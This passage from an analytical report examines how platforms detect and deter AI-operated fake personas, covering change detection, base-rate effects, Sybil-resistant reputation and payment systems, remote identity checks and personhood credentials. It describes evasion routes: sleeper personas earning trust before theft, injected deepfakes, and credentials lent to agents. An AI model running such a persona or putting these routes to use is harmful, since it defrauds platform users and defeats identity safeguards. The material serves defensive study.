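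Antonakaki and Ioannidis write that research on manipulation moved from single accounts to groups because sophisticated operations mix automated accounts with ones run by people. Combining evidence across accounts can expose both kinds, but unrelated customers of the same shopping agent would also share its defects and could look coordinated. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* suggests testing detectors on real users who post as often as bots do but don't coordinate, which is a harder and more realistic test than comparing bots with randomly chosen people.

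### When a genuine account changes hands

If an agent takes over a real person's account, the account's record begins with genuine behaviour and switches to Q at an unknown time. Adding up the evidence over the whole record would detect the switch slowly. After three years of genuine sessions, the total would be so far below zero that it would take about three more years of the agent's sessions to bring it back to zero.

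A standard solution is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM. The detector adds the log-likelihood ratio of each new session to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero. The total therefore stays low while the real owner is using the account and starts to climb soon after a takeover. When the total passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated series whose average shifts slightly after 500 observations. CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations after it occurred when the threshold was 2, but raised a false alarm at observation 112 when the threshold was 1.

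When false alarms are rare, the average delay is about ln(1/α)/D, where α is the number of false alarms per session. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, each with two sessions a day, and D = 0.02.

| False alarms per session | False alarms per day | Average delay after a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 460 sessions |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 690 sessions |

Cutting false alarms a hundredfold makes the delay only 50% longer. But an impostor can do a lot of damage in 460 sessions, so the platform needs a larger D. It can get one by comparing the account with its owner's past behavior instead of with people in general. If the owner used to scroll fully in 20% of sessions and the new operator does so in 60%, D rises to 0.38, and the delay at the stricter setting falls from 690 sessions to about 36, or 18 days.

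*Detecting Changed-Hands Online Review Accounts* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied change detection to accounts with a good reputation that reviewers sell to spammers. The program compares groups of reviews within an account and chooses the most useful style measures for each account, since one pair of writers may differ in sentence length and another in punctuation. No public dataset of sold accounts existed, so the researchers made 350 artificial ones, each combining the reviews of two unrelated people. The change would be harder to detect if a buyer tried to write like the seller.

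Kumarage, Garland and colleagues (2023), in *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines*, looked for the point where an AI model takes over a hijacked account. They checked several measures of style for changes and reported a takeover if at least 15% of the measures changed. Each test sequence had 25 tweets and ended with tweets written by GPT-2 or a similar model. When one person hadn't written enough tweets, they combined several people's, so some of the human sequences already contained a change of author. The study introduced a useful method, but it gives little evidence about current agents with access to the owner's old messages.

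Like a change in writing style, a change in behaviour can have several causes. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes the method of Kumarage and colleagues as a way to detect that an account "has been sold or automated", two quite different events. Behaviour might also change because the owner has broken a wrist or bought a new phone. *AI-based Identity Fraud Detection* (2025), a review of the research, lists changing user behaviour among the most common unsolved problems.

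### What a flag means when personas are rare

Suppose one account in 1,000 is AI-operated, and a detector has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among a million accounts, it catches 990 of the 1,000 personas and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 real people. Only 990 of its 10,980 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

The same answer follows from likelihood ratios. Before the test, the odds that an account is a persona are 1 to 999. A flag is 99 times as probable for a persona as for a person, so it raises the odds to 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10. The hypothetical habit that one person in 1,000 shares with personas can multiply the odds by at most 1,000, which raises them to about even, however long the detector watches.

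The table shows how much a lower false positive rate helps when recall is fixed at 99%. The last column gives the average number of independent sessions a persona would need to reach the threshold if D = 0.02.

| False positive rate | Real people flagged per million accounts | Share of flags that are correct | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% | 345 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 91% | 460 |
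| 0.0001% | 1 | 99.9% | 690 |

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts how Stefan Axelsson raised this problem in detecting computer intrusions in 2000, and argues that security researchers still have no clear idea how low a false alarm rate needs to be.

A platform can improve a detector's precision by using it only where personas are more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for high-value decisions. If one in 20 applicants for a large loan were a persona, 84% of the flags from the detector with a 1% false positive rate would be correct. The paper also recommends reporting precision for a range of base rates, because the true rate is rarely known.

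The share of accounts the detector flags is a poor estimate of the base rate. In the example it flags 1.1% of accounts, 11 times the true share of personas. The platform could subtract the expected false positives, but a small error in the assumed false positive rate would change the result greatly. If the platform assumed a rate of 0.9% instead of 1%, it would estimate that 0.2% of accounts were personas, double the true figure, and if it assumed 1.1%, it would estimate that there were none.

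Gallwitz (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, found a related mistake in research that used Botometer, which gives Twitter accounts a bot score. Researchers counted the accounts that scored above a cut-off they had chosen. But the right cut-off depends on how common bots are, so researchers who expected many bots could choose a low cut-off and find many.

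### Closing accounts and hearing appeals

If the platform closed every account that the detector flagged, it would remove about ten real people for each persona. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. If wrongly closing an account does 20 times as much harm as leaving a persona active, the platform should close an account only when the probability that it is a persona exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. At a base rate of one in 1,000, this requires a likelihood ratio of about 20,000 to 1, or nearly 500 sessions in the scrolling example. A milder measure, such as limiting messages to strangers, could begin much sooner because it harms a real person less and is easy to reverse.

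A second check can also help. In the example of the lender screening short credit files, a check with 90% recall, a 1% false positive rate, and errors independent of the detector's would raise precision from 9% to 90%. For its errors to be independent, the check would have to use different evidence, such as the account's links instead of its typing.

Appeals leave many mistakes uncorrected because some people never appeal. Suppose half of the 9,990 wrongly flagged people appeal, and reviewers restore 95% of their accounts. Suppose also that every persona appeals, since an agent can write the letter, and that reviewers wrongly restore 10% of them. The platform would still have closed the accounts of 5,245 real people and 891 personas, so 85% of the remaining closures would be wrong. If the platform then labelled everyone who didn't appeal as a persona, its training data would have the same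 problem as that of lenders that mislabel fraud.

Reviewers also need to know what the detector's score means. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" might be the probability that a text came from AI, the share of sentences that look AI-written, or a model's internal score converted to a percentage. Even if the score is a probability, it depends on the share of personas in the data used to calibrate it. If half of the accounts in that data were personas, a score of 98% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 49 to 1. On a platform where one account in 1,000 is a persona, an account with that score has about a 5% chance of being one. A reviewer who took the 98% literally would reject the appeals of many real people.

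## Reputation systems that make fake accounts unprofitable

A platform that can't reliably tell personas from people can still try to make false accounts cost more than they earn. Its reputation system has to handle two kinds of cheating. In the first, false accounts praise each other. For example, a seller who controls 100 buyer accounts can sell something to each, collect 100 five-star ratings, and lose only the platform's fees. In the second, someone with a bad record abandons their account and opens a new one.

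### Why newcomers start with little trust

Friedman and Resnick analysed the second kind in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). One of their examples is a woman who told an online eating-disorder group that she had the illness and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found out that she was lying, she moved to a group for sexual-abuse survivors, and then to another, and each new group was unaware of her record.

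In their model, members meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 points and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up the history of a name, but taking a new name is free. If members trusted every newcomer, a cheater could gain 2 points, change names and cheat again.

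A community can prevent people from cheating and then returning under a new name by making newcomers "pay their dues". In one model, newcomers have to accept that established members will sometimes cheat them. Members who cheat and change names then lose more as newcomers than they gained by cheating, so they keep their names and protect their reputations. In real markets, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear, or a newcomer who trades playing cards by post might have to send theirs first.

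In a large community, somebody cheats or presses the wrong key in almost every round, so even a kinder rule that distrusts newcomers only after somebody has cheated would rarely let them be trusted. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement in their model achieves significantly more cooperation than dues do. If a tenth of the members leave each round, the best possible average is about 0.95 points per round instead of 1. This loss is small for the community, but newcomers bear most of it at the start and recover only part of it later, when they collect dues from others.

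An entry fee has a similar effect without the mistreatment, but a fee high enough to deter a wealthy cheat may also keep out honest people with less money. The paper's preferred solution is a free identifier that each person can obtain only once, which requires some way of checking who has already had one.

Dues for newcomers are less effective against AI-operated personas when they take the form of waiting periods or tedious tasks, because an agent can wait with little effort. A fee holds up better because it is the same amount whether a person or an agent runs the account. Both kinds of dues mainly deter people who would cheat often and change names each time, since someone planning one large theft through a sleeper account has to meet them only once.

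### Which scores false accounts can raise

The main theoretical result on false praise is Cheng and Friedman's proof, in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005), that no symmetric reputation function can be fully resistant to Sybil accounts. As the computer scientist Traupman explains, a function is symmetric if relabelling the accounts doesn't change the scores. The scores depend only on the pattern of links between accounts.

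An attacker could build a copy of the entire network out of Sybil accounts, with the same links and ratings. A symmetric function would have to give the copy of the best-rated member the same score as the original. According to Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, this weakness affects both simple vote counts and scores in the style of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages.

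An asymmetric function can avoid the problem by starting from an account that the person asking already trusts, such as their own. Suppose Ana is choosing between two sellers, Rosa and Z. Rosa is honest, but Z's owner also controls 100 Sybil accounts, including X. Each link below has a limit, which is the amount of money one member trusts another with.

- Ana trusts Ben, Cara and Dev for $10 each.
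- Ben trusts Rosa for $8, and Cara trusts her for $6.
- Dev trusts X for $3.
- X trusts the other 99 Sybil accounts for $1,000 each, and all 100 trust Z for $1,000 each.

A vote count gives Rosa 2 and Z 100. A maximum-flow score treats the links as pipes and measures how much could flow at once from Ana to each seller. Rosa's score is 14, with 8 flowing through Ben and 6 through Cara. Z's score is only 3, because everything that reaches Z must pass through the link from Dev to X.

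| Situation | Votes for Rosa | Votes for Z | Flow to Rosa | Flow to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 100 | 14 | 3 |
| Z's operator adds 1,000 Sybil accounts | 2 | 1,100 | 14 | 3 |
| Ben also comes to trust X for $5 | 2 | 1,100 | 14 | 8 |

The flow to Z can never exceed the total limit on links from real people to Sybil accounts. These links are the attack edges that also limit random walks. The method's weakness, shown in the last row, is that a persona's score rises like an honest seller's if it wins real people's trust. An honest seller who joined yesterday scores 0, lower than Z.

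*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) applied the same idea to votes on online content and limited false votes to about one per attack edge. Theorists still disagree about how much protection is possible in general. According to a 2011 impossibility result, some reputation systems can't prevent very profitable Sybil attacks, but Stannat, Ileri and colleagues proved that the result fails under a stricter definition of what an attacker gains.

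A score can also mislead when it carries over from one kind of work to another. A seller might earn a perfect record with $5 phone cases and then list $2,000 laptops. In a simulation by Xia and Wang, an attacker with a perfect record in one cheap skill and none in another needed only one fabricated result to capture the tasks that required the second skill. The damage was smaller when no record carried over until an agent had done some of the new work, but an attacker could still get around this rule at some cost.

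### Ratings in markets for AI agents

Markets where AI agents hire and pay each other show what happens when almost anyone can leave a rating. The agents don't pose as humans, but one operator can control many of them. ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries where anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can rate it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all registrations and ratings on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 until May 13. They flagged reviewers who appeared to be working together, then recalculated the scores without those reviewers' ratings.

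| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of rated agents with no ratings left | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of giving a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry's built-in score is an average, and a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. Restricting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but fake reviewers could still easily inflate scores. On each blockchain, one extra rating of 100 would lift the median agent's average to 90. The standard leaves it to outside services to filter out false reviewers, but Xiong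 and colleagues found that the services meant to rate reviewers don't exist yet.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose first funds could be traced to the same source, but these flags are less certain than the costs. Some groups with shared funding behaved very suspiciously. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of them then did nothing more. Those 80 were funded through a smart contract (a program on the blockchain), which the flagging method doesn't count as a funder, so the method can also miss coordinated reviewers.

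But unrelated people can share a funder too, as customers of the same cryptocurrency exchange often do. Platforms also register agents in bulk for their users. One account associated with the platform Nookplot transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 agent identities to different addresses. If a platform like that also gave its users their first funds, the method would treat those users as one party.

On Base, 770 ratings cited a payment as proof that the reviewer had used the agent, and 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings with no proof. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such proof means little, because the registry never checks it. However, 669 of the ratings cited payments that do appear on the blockchain, and at least 612 of those must have come from flagged reviewers. These reviewers may have copied other people's payment references or paid an accomplice, but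 some may have been real customers whom the method wrongly flagged.

The flagged reviewers' motives are also unclear. Among agents that also had other ratings, flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. On Base, 41% of the rated agents had no registration file, so they may never have offered a service. The percentages are therefore decent evidence of mass-produced ratings but much weaker evidence of fraud, and the study didn't examine whether anyone lost money.

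### Scores that cost money to raise

A rating on these registries typically costs less than six cents, partly because the reviewer doesn't have to buy anything. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates scores from payments instead of ratings. It uses 66 million payments that software agents made between March 23 and August 26, 2026, through x402, a protocol for paying for web requests. The 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 providers a total of $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent.

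Anduin scores a provider from a particular buyer's point of view. Suppose Ana's agent has paid a translation service $4 and is looking for a weather service. Two other customers of the translation service have used the same weather service. One paid each service $8, and the other paid each $1. The maximum flow from Ana to the weather service is 4, because she has spent only $4. Plain maximum flow produced ties for 78% of buyers, so the researchers prefer a version that multiplies Ana's $4 by the number of fellow customers who used the weather service, which gives a score of 8 here.

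An attacker could create thousands of fake customers for a fake weather service, but those accounts would count as Ana's fellow customers only if they paid the translation service. Ramji and colleagues proved that an attacker can't raise the fake provider's score above the amount the attacker spends on honest providers, however many accounts share the spending.

They then simulated attacks on 813 buyers who had spent $41,331 in the previous 90 days. Getting a false provider ranked first for all 813 would cost an attacker $8,259, or 20% of what the buyers had spent. With a simpler score that counts fellow customers regardless of how much they spent, the same attack would cost $358. The two scores were about equally good at predicting which new provider a buyer would try next, ranking it first for 22.8% and 23.2% of buyers.

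The 20% figure is for the hardest attack tested. Getting into every buyer's top 25, out of about 380 candidates, would cost $554, or 1.3% of the buyers' spending. Ranking first for the biggest buyer alone would cost $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer spent. An attacker who expected to take more than these amounts from the buyers could still profit.

The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has already paid the false provider. A persona could sell a useful service for months, and payments from real customers would raise its score without Sybil accounts. Sleeper accounts use this approach, which takes more work than faking ratings.

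This protection also slows down honest newcomers. A new provider has no score with Ana until it sells to someone who shares one of her existing providers. A new buyer has no scores to consult before a first purchase, so Ramji and colleagues suggest starting with a list of approved providers.

### Limiting how much a buyer can lose

Anduin makes a high ranking expensive but doesn't limit what buyers then pay a false provider. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system that limits the possible loss. As in Ana's marketplace, every link of trust has a limit in money. A payment goes through only if the unused trust between buyer and seller covers it, and the system reserves that amount of trust until the buyer reports on the result. A good report releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller worth the amount paid. A bad report permanently removes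 the reserved trust.

In the first row of the earlier table, Ana could have at most $3 at risk with Z. If Dev were also waiting for something from Z, they would share that $3 limit. At any moment, all honest buyers together can lose no more than the trust that honest members have extended to the attacker's accounts. Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 Sybil accounts, and the possible loss stayed within the limit. Under two other policies, which set payment limits by the number or value of good reports, the possible loss grew in proportion to the number of Sybil accounts.

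The limit caps how much a seller can steal at any one time, so losses over a year can exceed it. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the system releases the trust and the seller can use it again. Good service also raises the limit, so a persona that delivers $2,000 of honest work can gain $2,000 of trust and later steal that amount, much as a sleeper borrower gets a higher credit limit before a bust-out.

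A new provider has to pay a non-refundable fee equal to its starting trust, so $20 of trust costs $20. Opening Sybil accounts just to exploit the starting trust therefore gains nothing, but an honest provider has to earn the fee back. Honest buyers may also have their payments refused. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. Even under the loosest settings, only 50 went through, mostly because no route between buyer and seller had enough trust. On larger and denser simulated networks, nearly all payments went through.

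Approving a common payment on Ethereum would also cost between $0.04 and $0.21. That is at least four times the median payment in Anduin's data, so the system makes more sense for larger purchases.

### When a persona is worth running

Whether these costs deter an operator depends on how much a persona can earn and how likely it is to survive. Suppose a persona has to stay active for 18 months to gain $15,000, and the platform catches 5% of the remaining personas each month. The chance of lasting 18 months is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, so the expected gain is about $5,960. If the platform catches 20% a month, the chance falls to 1.8% and the expected gain to about $270.

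The operator also has running costs until the platform catches the persona. This takes an average of 12 months at the lower rate, counting personas that reach the end, and five months at the higher rate. The table compares a person who spends 20 hours a month on the account, at $20 an hour, with an AI agent that costs $20 a month. The last column adds a non-refundable entry cost of $300. All these costs are invented for illustration.

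| Caught each month | Expected gain | Profit, run by hand | Profit, run by AI | Profit, run by AI with entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5,960 | $1,140 | $5,720 | $5,420 |
| 10% | $2,250 | −$1,150 | $2,080 | $1,780 |
| 20% | $270 | −$1,690 | $170 | −$130 |

When a human runs the persona, it stops being profitable once the platform catches about 7% of such personas a month. Cheap AI labour raises that threshold to about 25%, and the entry cost lowers it to about 18%. A detector that deterred human operators may therefore not deter operators who use AI, even if it catches the same share of personas as before.

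An operator with 1,000 personas could expect about 18 to succeed, for a total profit of roughly $170,000, or $170 per persona. With the entry cost, the same operator would lose about $130,000.

A detector that misses 80% of personas each month can still deter their operators because a persona has to get past it 18 times. This works only if each month brings a fresh chance of being caught. If 20% of personas had an obvious flaw and the rest looked just like real people to the detector, it would catch the first group in the first month and no others afterwards, and the expected gain would be $12,000. Changing the kind of check from month to month would help, since a persona that passes one may fail another.

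Frequent checks also produce more false accusations. If a monthly check has a false positive rate of 1% and its mistakes are random, it will wrongly flag about 17% of honest members at least once in 18 months. A platform might do better to limit how much a persona can steal. If the limit were $500 and a persona still needed 18 months to reach the point where it could steal that much, its operator would lose about $40 on average, even if the platform caught only 5% of personas each month.

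A $300 entry fee would keep out many honest people, which is the drawback of entry costs that Friedman and Resnick identified. They also mention a bond, which a member loses only after breaking the rules. At a 20% monthly catch rate, nearly every persona would lose its bond, so a $300 bond would deter almost as well as a $300 fee. Honest members would get their money back when they left, but they would still need $300 to join and would have to trust whoever decides that a member has broken the rules. Anyone the platform wrongly flagged could lose the money as well as the account.

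Costs like these do much less to deter operators who aren't trying to make money from the platform. The group behind the seven fake journalists wanted published articles and would probably have treated a $300 fee as a routine expense.

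## Identity checks and proof that a person exists

Friedman and Resnick's preferred one-per-person identifier needs an issuer who can recognise anyone who comes back for another. Banks and employers do something similar when they check an applicant's official identity. A newer proposal, the personhood credential, is a digital proof that its holder is a real person. It need not reveal who the person is, and each person can usually hold only one. Identity checks and personhood credentials both put the strictest test at the start, so a human helper could pass it for an AI-operated persona and then leave an agent to run the account for years.

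### The steps of a remote identity check

A remote check usually starts with photographs of an identity document and a selfie or short video. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US government's standard for these checks.

| Step | What it establishes | What the standard requires |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | The document is genuine | Accept at most 10% of forgeries and reject at most 10% of genuine documents |
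| Record match | The details are accurate | Use an authoritative or credible source |
| Face comparison | The applicant looks like the person in the document | Accept at most 1 in 10,000 wrong people and reject at most 1 in 100 right ones |
| Liveness test | A live person is in front of the camera | Accept fewer than 7% of impostor attempts |

Sam, the invented copywriter with a child's Social Security number, would have to use a forged licence. If the document check missed the forgery, the face comparison would be little help, because the photograph on a forged licence can show the fraudster. The fraudster, a live person, would also pass the liveness test. The record match should still fail.

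When someone uses a stolen identity, the details match the official record, so the bank depends on comparing faces. But it may have only the photograph on the submitted document to compare the person's face with. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) noted that even the paid American service for checking driving licences didn't offer a comparison with the photograph on the official record. Face comparison is the most accurate step, but in that case it is only as reliable as the document check, which has one of the loosest limits.

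Some passports and national identity cards avoid this problem with a chip that holds a digitally signed copy of the owner's details and photograph. A forger can't change the photograph without invalidating the signature. American cards often have no such chip, so applicants send a picture of the card instead.

Software can also meet the standard while rejecting many real people's genuine documents. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them use forged documents. Software that only just met the standard would accept 10 forgeries and reject 990 genuine documents, so 92% of the documents it rejected would be genuine.

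### How products performed in government tests

The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, which ran from July 2025 to January 2026. It set minimum thresholds and stricter goals for each kind of check. "Active" liveness tests require the applicant to do something, such as turn their head, while "passive" ones only analyse the images.

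| Check | Products tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison | 16 | 10 met every threshold, and 5 met the goals |
| Active liveness | 6 | The best accepted none of the attacks |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 met every threshold |
| Document check | 7 | 1 met the security target |

The face comparison results come from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. This part of the test used 1,632 volunteers and ordinary smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. The liveness results are less independent because they come from two vendors that did well: Identy.io, whose claim appears in Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*, and Paravision (2026).

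Document checks did worst in the DHS RIVR test. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one product met the security target and another met the target for accepting genuine documents, but none met both. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) reports that the test used over 2,000 documents and that nearly half the products, presumably three of the seven, did no better than chance. Microblink sells document checks and did well in the test, so it has a reason to stress its competitors' failures. But both sources indicate that the document check is the weak step, and the face comparison depends on it.

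The liveness results cover presentation attacks, in which someone shows a real camera a false face, such as a mask or a picture on a screen. An attacker can also inject a deepfake, replacing the camera's output with generated or altered video before it reaches the company's server. Temoshok and colleagues warn that every type of remote check is somewhat vulnerable to injection, including a live video call with a trained employee. Liveness tests make injection harder but don't reliably stop it, so a product that blocked every mask could still accept an injected video.

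The standard requires companies to look for virtual cameras and signs of altered media. They must also test their software against known forgeries and tell clients who ask how many it missed. The standard limits how often a presentation attack may succeed but sets no such limit for injected deepfakes, so a bank choosing a supplier should ask how many forgeries its software missed.

On a live call, the employee also has to make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object between the camera and their face. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could increasingly imitate requested movements. If the face visibly breaks up, that is still good evidence of a forgery, but completing the movement without visible glitches is becoming weaker evidence that the applicant is real.

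An AI agent has no face, so it can pass a well-designed face check only with forged media or a person's help. If nobody repeats the check, the person has to help only once.

### Remote workers under stolen names

An impostor who passes a company's entry checks can then work there remotely under a stolen identity. In April 2026, a US court sentenced two US residents for running operations that placed such workers in more than 100 American companies. The workers used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans, and the scheme earned over $5 million for the North Korean government. PYMNTS's *Fake Employees Are Banks' Newest Insider Threat* (2026) summarises the case, citing the Department of Justice.

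As far as this account shows, people did all the work. Two organised the scheme, and others held the jobs. PYMNTS presents the case as an example of what generative AI makes possible, and cites Cloudflare on tools that can fake video interviews, identity documents and portfolios, but it doesn't connect any of those tools to this case. The case is therefore good evidence about patient impostors, but it doesn't show what AI agents can do in a job.

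The earnings average about $50,000 per company, several months' pay for many technical workers, so some of the false employees probably kept their jobs for a long time. The department's announcement doesn't say whether any of them set off security alerts, so we can't judge from this case how well the companies' monitoring worked.

A background check would have helped little, because it would have examined the real history of the person whose name the worker was using. NIST, which publishes the US standard, recommends face comparison, liveness tests and contact through a separate channel to counter identity theft. The standard also requires a notice to a confirmed postal address or phone number after a successful check, with instructions for anyone who didn't apply. If such a notice had gone to each victim's own address, rather than one the impostor supplied, some of the 80 victims might have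 learned of the fraud within days.

After hiring someone, an employer could check their identity again by asking them to collect their laptop in person, or by repeating the face comparison before giving them access to sensitive systems. Most employers have little reason to do this for someone whose work is good.

A worker could also pass every check honestly and then have an AI agent do the job. The documents, face and background would all be genuine, and colleagues would be wrong only about who was writing to them. No identity check at hiring could reveal this, because the deception would not have started yet.

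### How a personhood credential works

Banks and employers need to know who someone is, but a forum or dating site may only need to know that each account belongs to a different person. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials for such sites. The design relies on AI being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography. The paper doesn't endorse any particular scheme, but Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded World, the largest scheme discussed below.

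In one possible design, Ana first shows an issuer that she is a real person who has not enrolled before. Her phone creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to a list. When she joins a dating site, her phone sends the site a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she holds a secret key matching some entry on the list without revealing which entry.

Her phone also combines the secret key with the site's name to produce a code. The same key always gives the same code on that site, so the site can refuse her a second account or keep her out after a ban. A forum would receive a different code, and the two sites couldn't match them, even with the issuer's help.

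This kind of credential protects well against Sybil accounts, because someone who wants 1,000 accounts needs 1,000 credentials. It protects much less well against a persona that imitates a particular person. A persona that copies a journalist could carry a genuine credential borrowed from somebody else, and the credential would show only that some real person had enrolled. Adler and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that sites ban impersonators and use the code to prevent their return.

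The site also has to trust the issuer, which could secretly add keys for people who don't exist. The privacy protections would make those accounts hard to find, because a false key produces the same kind of proof as Ana's. An outside auditor could compare the number of keys with the number of people enrolled, but only if the issuer kept suitable records. Adler and colleagues recommend audits partly because a trustworthy issuer may later become untrustworthy.

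They also prefer several competing issuers, so that no single one can exclude a person from online life. This weakens the limit on accounts per person. If a site accepts credentials from five issuers, each person can open five accounts, and an operator needs only 200 helpers, rather than 1,000, for 1,000 personas.

### Documents, irises and vouching

Issuers need a way to recognise someone who has already enrolled, and there are three main options.

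| Basis | How the issuer limits people to one credential | Present scale |
|---|---|---|
| Government document | Records that a passport or tax number has been used | EU states must offer digital wallets by the end of 2026 |
| Iris scan (World ID) | Compares each new iris with earlier ones | About 17.9 million people in April 2026 |
| Social vouching | Relies on members who already have credentials | Unclear |

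Governments have the widest reach because they have already given most adults an identity document. *Biometrics, Digital Identity and GDPR* (Age Verification Providers Association, 2026) gives the deadline for EU states to offer digital identity wallets. That obligation is weak evidence of how many people will use the wallets, and a wallet that reveals its owner's name isn't a personhood credential. The association, which represents companies that check ages, also warns that a Spanish data protection decision now before the courts could have serious consequences for the wallets.

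World ID uses the Orb, a device that photographs people's irises. The company claims 17.9 million sign-ups, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). This is presumably the number of people scanned, since Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reported 26.1 million ID holders a year earlier, of whom only 12.35 million had visited an Orb. World had predicted a billion users by 2023. About 1.1 million of its current users are in North America, so an American site that required World ID would turn away almost everyone.

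Comparing each newcomer with millions of earlier users is also harder than comparing a face with one document. The US standard allows a wrong match in at most one of every 1,000 such searches. At that rate, 17.9 million enrolments would include about 17,900 new people mistaken for existing users. World's actual error rate may be far lower. The standard requires a human review before a company refuses anyone because of a match, but the reviewer would have little to examine in a scheme that doesn't collect names.

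In social vouching, a few trusted people start the network, perhaps after meeting in person, and then vouch for others, without documents or body measurements. Adler and colleagues consider this a good way to confirm that someone exists but a poor way to confirm that they have enrolled only once, since a person could join under one name through coworkers and under another through a sports club. Social vouching also shares a weakness with friendship networks, because a persona that wins real people's trust looks like a real newcomer.

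### World's disputes with regulators

World's main legal problem is how it handles iris codes, the numerical descriptions it uses to recognise people who return. The Bavaria Data Protection Authority for the Private Sector (2025) reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing these codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024, and ordered it to erase codes it had collected. The company replied that it no longer used the process the regulator had judged. It now splits each code into three encrypted pieces and deletes the original, according to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*.

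Tools for Humanity planned to resume iris scanning in Spain in February 2026. The Spanish regulator issued a preventive warning that this could break data protection law. The warning was not a fine or a finding that the company had broken the law (PPC Land, *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks*). The company then postponed the launch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

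Other countries have gone further. Thailand suspended World's iris scans and demanded the deletion of data from 1.2 million people, according to Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics*. Biometric Update also reported an "immediate and permanent" closure order in Colombia in October 2025 and a suspension in Indonesia that May. The Philippines ordered a halt too. Tools for Humanity responded in CoinGeek's *Philippines orders Tools for Humanity to halt data processing* that it obeyed the law there and that the Orb sends the images only to the user's phone.

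Better consent forms or encryption may settle some of these disputes, but deletion creates a more basic conflict. An issuer that erases everything derived from a person's iris can't tell whether that person later enrols again, while one that keeps enough to recognise them still holds biometric information about someone who may have asked to leave. The problem is milder for schemes based on documents, because governments can replace a passport number but not an iris.

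### When someone else uses the credential

A personhood credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that the same person is using the account now. The holder might have lent or sold the credential, had it stolen, or given an AI agent permission to use it. The site receives the same valid proof in all four cases.

Proof-of-personhood credentials become less useful for detecting personas as more personas obtain them. Suppose 60% of a dating site's real members have a credential and 3% of its personas have borrowed one. A real member is then 20 times as likely as a persona to have one. If lending became common and 30% of personas had one, a real member would be only twice as likely to have one.

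Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if sites allow unlimited use of a credential, with people verifying accounts and handing them over to AI. Bots can already get around CAPTCHAs in a similar way, by sending them to human workers for a fraction of a cent each. A limit of one account per credential discourages lending, because the lender gives up their own account on that site.

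However, the privacy protections weaken this deterrent. Because sites can't link their codes, one person could lend a credential to a persona on each of 50 sites. If one site discovered the deception and banned its persona, the ban wouldn't help the other 49 detect theirs.

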